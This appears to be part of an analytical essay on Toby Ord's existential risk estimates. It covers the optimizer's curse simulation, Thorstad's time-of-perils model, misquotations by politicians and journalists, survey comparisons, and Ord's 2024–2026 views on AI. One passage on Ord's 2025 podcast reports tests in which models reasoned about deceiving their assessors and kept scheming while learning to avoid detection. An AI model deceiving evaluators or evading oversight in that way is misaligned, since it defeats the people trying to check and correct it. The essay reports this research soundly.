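The threat with the highest estimate typically looks like a 1 in 100 risk when the true risk is nearer 1 in a million. The median overestimate is a factor of about 60,000 with 100 threats and about 1,000 with ten. Reducing the standard deviation from 2 to 1 makes the overestimate roughly 100 times smaller.

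The curse also inflates the estimates most for the threats that people understand least. In another version, half the threats had a standard deviation of 1 and half had 2. The top threat in the more uncertain group looked 175 times as dangerous as the top threat in the other group, but was really about a quarter as dangerous. For comparison, Ord's estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war.

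titotal, who built the simulation, gives several reasons to expect such large errors. When researchers asked members of the public for a percentage, the median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 was 5 percent. When they asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, it was 1 in 15 million. People also mistake high estimates for humility. Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes may feel that 5 percent is a modest guess for a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years, when the scientific figure is about 1 in 14,000.

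However, the simulated evaluator reports each noisy estimate unadjusted, while a credence should already combine the evidence with a prior. If the prior and the assumed size of the errors are right, the curse disappears. Threats with a credence of 5 percent will then have an average true risk of 5 percent, whether or not they came top of a list. In one run of the simulation, the winner had an estimate of 6.64 percent and a true risk of 0.00002 percent. An evaluator who knew how the simulation worked would have seen that such a high estimate was almost certainly an error, and Bayes' rule would have given a credence of about 1 in 40,000. That credence would need no further discount for coming first.

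So the question is whether Ord's prior was reasonable. His AI figure is already an average over many possible values rather than a raw estimate. But his starting range for losing control was 5 to 95 percent, while in the simulation any risk above 1 percent is extraordinarily rare. Anyone who accepts the simulation's prior will think Ord's figure is far too high even before any ranking.

The evidence for that prior is weak. Power laws describe the sizes of earthquakes, wars and terrorist attacks, but each of those compares events of one kind, while the prior compares different kinds of threat. The simulation's author concedes that the argument is most likely to fail here. The simulation also usually ranks a different threat first each time, while real researchers keep naming the same few. The author replies that these researchers influence one another, so an early mistake could have spread.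 That is plausible, and it is a good reason to ask whether Ord discounted his most speculative estimates enough. The factor of 50,000 or more depends on the assumed prior, so it can't be used to correct his table.

### What would follow if the risk were 1 in 6

If humanity faced a 1 in 6 risk every century, its chance of surviving ten centuries would be (5/6)^10, or about 16 percent. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) argues that a risk that stays this high weakens the case for reducing it now, because saving humanity this century would probably save it for only a few more.

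He starts from a simple model developed by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, in which every century has the same value v and the same risk r. If humanity gets through the present century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v/r. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of getting through by f × r. The benefit is the product of the two:

f × r × v/r = f × v

Halving the risk is worth half a century of human existence, whether it falls from 20 percent to 10 or from 2 percent to 1. A cut of a fixed size, such as a tenth of a percentage point, is worth less when the risk is high. It is worth 100 times as much when the risk is 0.2 percent as when it is 20 percent. Ord accepts this result. He told Wiblin and colleagues that in this model, work on existential risk is important but not overwhelmingly so.

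Ord doesn't think the risk will stay constant, though. He thinks the precipice can last only a handful of centuries, because humanity will either bring the risk down or fail. That greatly changes the result. Thorstad calculates that if the risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and 0.01 percent per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 160 centuries of human existence. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth only three. If it lasts two centuries but the later risk is 1 percent per century, the cut is worth 1.6.

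The case for overwhelming importance therefore depends on the danger ending soon and the later risk being tiny, and Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting either. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, but doesn't explain how that would reduce the risk that much. Some economists expect richer societies to spend more on safety, but their model treats consumption as the source of the danger, whereas most of the risk Ord estimates comes from new technology. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but these contribute almost nothing to Ord's total.

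Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing the other risks. That is a large omission, since AI is also the largest risk in the table. Ord describes the AI risk as the danger of a transition, which humanity might have to survive only once. Even so, the other risks total about 8.7 percent if they are independent. If they stayed at that level every century, humanity would have about a 40 percent chance of surviving ten more centuries, so they would have to fall a long way too.

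## How have the numbers been used, and has Ord changed them?

Thorstad uses a risk of roughly this size only as a premise. Politicians and journalists more often repeat 1 in 6 as a finding, and many of them misstate which event it refers to.

### How the figure has spread

In a 2023 article reprinted by the technology site Stuff, Stern wrote that Ord's estimate drew headlines when the book came out and has been influential since. He gave the example of a speech by the Australian politician Andrew Leigh, who had already used the estimate in his 2021 book, *What's the Worst That Could Happen?* In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian foreign policy think tank, Leigh presented it as the chance of a "species-ending event" in the next century. A reviewer of Leigh's book then wrote of a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction, and also treated Ord's estimates for individual risks as chances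 of extinction.

Leigh, by then an assistant minister, returned to the subject in May 2026 in *The economics of human extinction*, a lecture that the Australian Treasury published. He defined extinction as the complete loss of the species, with "No survivors, no recovery, no second act", and said Ord put the odds of "such a catastrophe" at 1 in 6. The news agency AAP quoted both statements in *Fears rogue AI could lead to ultimate demise of humans*. Later in the lecture, Leigh used Ord's term, "existential catastrophe", and said a disaster that made recovery impossible might belong in the same category.

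The difference between existential catastrophe and extinction matters for Leigh's social welfare formula, which multiplies the value of each year's consumption by a survival term. The term is 1 while humanity exists and 0 after extinction. If an AI system took control and kept billions of people alive, Ord would count an existential catastrophe, but the survival term would stay at 1. So 1 in 6 is too high a probability for the term dropping to 0. But Leigh doesn't put that number into the formula. He uses the table to choose his two case studies, AI and engineered pandemics, which make up about three-quarters of Ord's total. The same choice would probably make sense if the table counted only extinctions. Even if only a tenth of the AI catastrophes were extinctions, their probability would be 1 percent, ten times Ord's whole estimate for nuclear war.

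Leigh thanks Ord for comments on earlier drafts. Ord himself has sometimes worded the estimate loosely. In the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* (2020), he put the chance that "we don't get through the next hundred years" at about 1 in 6. That figure includes futures in which people are still alive, which few readers would guess from his wording.

Some retellings also change the conditions on Ord's estimates. In a *Risky Business* report on a seminar Ord gave at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, Anisa Lacey wrote that he saw a one-sixth chance of human extinction "if we don't move to reduce these threats". Ord's figure under that condition is about 1 in 3. Neither Lacey nor Leigh mentions that each estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Leigh discusses uncertainty at length, but mainly warns that the true risk may be higher than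 the estimate.

The Uniting Church Victoria and Tasmania's *The future of humanity* reports Ord's main figures accurately in a few lines. It keeps the phrase "existential catastrophe" and quotes his caution that "No one can say for sure".

The most prominent use of Ord's work included none of his estimates. Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, quoted him at the United Nations in September 2021. In *PM speech at the UN General Assembly*, Johnson (2021) said humanity was like a 16-year-old, "just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble". He named Ord but not the book. The speech was about climate change, which Ord gives only a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next century. It is therefore evidence that Ord's way of describing humanity's situation had reached a head of government, but not that anyone in government had adopted his ranking of the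 risks.

### What other people estimate

Leigh also said that expert surveys had produced figures similar to Ord's. The table below compares several of them. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting contests.

| Who gave the estimate | When | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe | About 2120 | 17 percent |
| People at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks | 2008 | Extinction | 2100 | Median 19 percent |
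| Superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | Median 1 percent |
| Domain experts in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | Median 6 percent |
| 2,778 AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment, from AI | Varied with the question | Median 5 or 10 percent |
| 59 people at a summit on existential risk | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent human disempowerment | 2100 | Median 25 percent, mean 34 percent |

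The 2008 median is numerically closest to Ord's total, but it covers only extinction, so the people at the conference were more pessimistic than he is. They also divided the risk differently. Their median for extinction through nuclear war was 1 percent, ten times Ord's estimate for any existential catastrophe from nuclear war. They gave 5 percent each to AI and to weapons made with molecular nanotechnology. Ord includes the nanotechnology weapons in his 2 percent for "other" risks.

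The tournament counted humanity as extinct only if fewer than 5,000 people remained, whereas Ord's estimates also cover a collapse that left a million survivors with no prospect of rebuilding. The tournament's narrower definition could explain some of the gap between 17 percent and 1 percent, but probably not all of it, since Ord thinks his largest risks could kill everyone. The tournament also ended before ChatGPT came out. Individual estimates varied widely around the medians. Excluding seven participants who answered zero, estimates of extinction from AI ran from about 1 in a million at the 5th percentile to 37 percent at the 95th.

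The 2026 question, by contrast, may cover more than Ord's definition. "Permanent human disempowerment" sounds like the loss of control Ord describes, but respondents read it in different ways. One put extinction below 10 percent, saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad. Another counted only futures that preserved few or none of humanity's values. The middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50 percent, a wide range for people who work in the same field and met at the same event.

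They were also there because they worry about these risks. Someone who concludes that the danger is negligible is unlikely to spend a career on it or attend a summit about it. The organisers of the 2026 survey acknowledged this, and they could publish answers only from people who agreed to share them. The 2008 conference had the same problem, and was hosted by the Future of Humanity Institute, where Ord later worked on *The Precipice*.

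Ord may also have influenced the people whose estimates now seem to support his. He says many people working on the biggest risks tell him his book inspired them to do so. Others use his table as a starting point. One researcher, who put the AI risk at between 0.1 and 1 percent, was asked whether they were more optimistic than Ord about the total and about unforeseen dangers. They replied that his AI estimate was the only one they meaningfully disagreed with. They may have considered every row carefully, or they may have stayed close to his other numbers because they had no strong reason to move away from them, a tendency psychologists call anchoring.

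Anchoring can't explain the 2008 result, which came twelve years before the book, but that community could have influenced Ord. Agreement between Ord and people who learned about the subject from him, or who taught it to him, is weak evidence that any of them is right. The superforecasters were not chosen for their concern about existential risk, and their median was by far the lowest. Their result is a reason to doubt Ord's 1 in 6, but it can't simply replace his estimate, because they have no record of success with century-long questions either.

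### Ord's review in 2024

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord went through four of the biggest risks. He thought that climate risk had gone down, that nuclear risk had gone up, and that a lot had changed with pandemics and AI, but in no clear overall direction. He gave no new numbers, saying that the old ones were mostly rounded to the nearest factor of ten and that "none of them have moved that far."

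Much of the existential risk from climate change comes from the worst cases, and two of those had become less likely. Many of the most severe predictions assumed the highest of four standard paths for greenhouse gas emissions. By 2024 the world was heading for somewhere between the lowest two. Scientists had also narrowed their estimates of climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow if carbon dioxide doubled from its pre-industrial level. When Ord wrote the book, the UN's climate panel gave about a two-thirds chance that climate sensitivity was between 1.5 and 4.5°C, which left roughly a 1 in 6 chance that it was higher. The panel has since narrowed the likely range to between 2.5 and 4°C and given a 95 percent chance that the value is below 5°C.

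Ord distinguishes between these changes. Cutting emissions made the world safer. The research on climate sensitivity showed that the danger had probably always been smaller than people feared, which can lower an estimate without reducing the risk itself.

Ord was worried about both the chance of nuclear war and the damage it could do. In the book he had called it "almost unthinkable" that great powers would fight each other within the decade. Russia's invasion of Ukraine then brought nuclear powers closer to war than people had expected when he was writing, though not as close as in the Cuban missile crisis. The United States and Russia had extended New START, the main treaty limiting their nuclear weapons, at the last minute under President Biden. Ord warned that they could not renew it again, and it expired in February 2026.

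Ord expected warhead numbers, which had been falling since 1986, to rise again, perhaps by a lot. He doubted that a nuclear war with existing arsenals could cause extinction, but larger arsenals would weaken those doubts. If, for illustration, the chance of a full-scale war and the chance that it would end humanity's potential had both doubled, the risk would be 1 in 250, four times the published figure. Ord made no such calculation, and his remark about how little the numbers had moved suggests a smaller increase. He also noted that the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45 percent of the funding for work on nuclear risk, had left the field.

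COVID-19 tested some of Ord's assumptions about how people respond to an existential risk, although it was never one itself. He had written that humanity would unite against a clear and present danger. People did so for a few months, then split along the usual national and political lines. He had expected better from the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control. Biosecurity experts had predicted a burst of spending followed by neglect, but in Britain and the United States even the burst was disappointing. The weak response matters because Ord's total estimate of 1 in 6 assumes that people will respond to warnings.

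There was also good news, as several vaccines were ready within a year, when experts had expected to wait at least two. Metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, could reveal an unknown pathogen in waste water before doctors notice an outbreak. Better ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light could slow the spread of almost any airborne disease, including an engineered one, with little effort from the public. But laboratories continued, much as before, to run experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, although Ord thought it very plausible that COVID had escaped from a laboratory. He also expected language models to increase the number of people able to make a biological weapon, unless developers removed the models' ability to help.

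The overall effect of the changes in AI was harder to judge. The most advanced general systems of 2019 were game-playing programs that learned by trial and error to beat any opponent, and nobody knew how to teach them human values. Language models first learn by predicting text that people have written, so they know a great deal about human values. They also don't pursue goals by default. The takeover scenario in *The Precipice* therefore doesn't directly apply to them. Ord said the remaining problem is making them care about human values. But he also noted that the AI race had grown from a few laboratories to some of the largest companies in the world, with more pressure to release systems early. Meanwhile, governments had begun to take the danger seriously. In late 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, and Britain and the United States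 set up safety institutes.

### What he has said about AI since

In June 2025, Wiblin asked Ord on the 80,000 Hours podcast whether his 1 in 10 estimate for AI had gone up or down. "I'm not sure," Ord replied. He called it a gift that the technology had turned out to imitate human reasoning and values, and noted that nobody had steered it that way for safety. He was still very concerned that companies would cut corners to win the race.

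He also described a change that might slow the arrival of dangerous systems. Companies had relied mostly on more training to improve their models, but they had begun to let the models compute for longer on each task, which makes each use more expensive. A system able to do human-level work might at first cost $10,000 an hour instead of $1, which would give society time to study it before it spread.

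In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, a podcast episode from November 2025, Ord explained that developers were again using trial-and-error training, on top of text prediction, and that it was making language models behave more like agents with goals. He described tests in which a model reasoned about how to deceive the people assessing it. In another experiment, researchers trained a model to stop scheming, but it kept scheming and learned to avoid detection. Ord's book had called the case for existential risk from AI the most speculative of any major risk, but he now described it as "certainly less speculative now". He said that AI posed the greatest risk at the moment, especially for this decade, but he still thought it plausible that things would turn out well.

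In the same episode he listed four main dangers: a takeover by AI, a takeover by people using AI, extinction through weapons that AI helps design, and a gradual loss of power as AI systems outcompete humans. He didn't know which was most serious. Anyone who gives a new figure for AI would have to specify which of these it covers. If a terrorist used AI to create a pandemic, for example, that could belong in either of the two largest rows of the 2020 table.

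Ord has been much more specific about AI timelines. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an 80,000 Hours interview recorded that July, he gave 2038 as his median for transformative AI, which he defines as systems capable of taking over the world and at least doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. His 80 percent interval runs from about three years to more than a hundred. Elsewhere he has put the chance of such AI within five years at about 1 in 5. The 80,000 Hours summary of the interview includes no new estimate of existential risk, and Ord doesn't appear to have published a replacement for the 1 in 10. He argued instead that even a 1 percent chance of extinction would mean some 80 million expected deaths, and that efforts to reduce the risk are nowhere near proportionate to that.

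Ord's forecast for advanced AI does seem to have moved much earlier. In 2020 he gave an even chance of AI more intelligent than humanity being developed within a century, which put his median at around 2120. His median is now 12 years away, for a kind of AI that is at least as significant.

A rough calculation, not Ord's own, shows how this could change the table. The 80 percent interval leaves 10 percent at each end, and its upper end lies beyond a hundred years, so the chance of transformative AI within a century is a little under 90 percent. Multiplying that by his 2020 figure of 20 percent for losing control gives an AI risk of a little under 18 percent, compared with the original 10 percent. If the other rows stayed the same and the risks were independent, the total would rise from about 1 in 6 to about 1 in 4.

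The 20 percent chance of losing control is the weak point, because Ord gave it for AI "more intelligent than humanity", while his newer definition requires systems powerful enough to take over. Losing control of such systems might be more likely. But language models understand human values far better than the systems he had in mind in 2020, and researchers can currently read much of their reasoning in plain English. Someone who accepts the new dates and still puts the AI risk at 10 percent must have lowered the chance of losing control to about 11 percent.

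Human-level AI could be harder to control if it arrives sooner. In the 2026 survey, people who expected it sooner tended to give higher estimates of existential risk, though the correlation was weak. Ord thinks AI systems improving their successors probably won't cause an explosion in capabilities, but he considers one a credible possibility. He worries that if five years of progress happened in one, there might not be the smaller failures that would otherwise lead people to regulate AI or make it safer.
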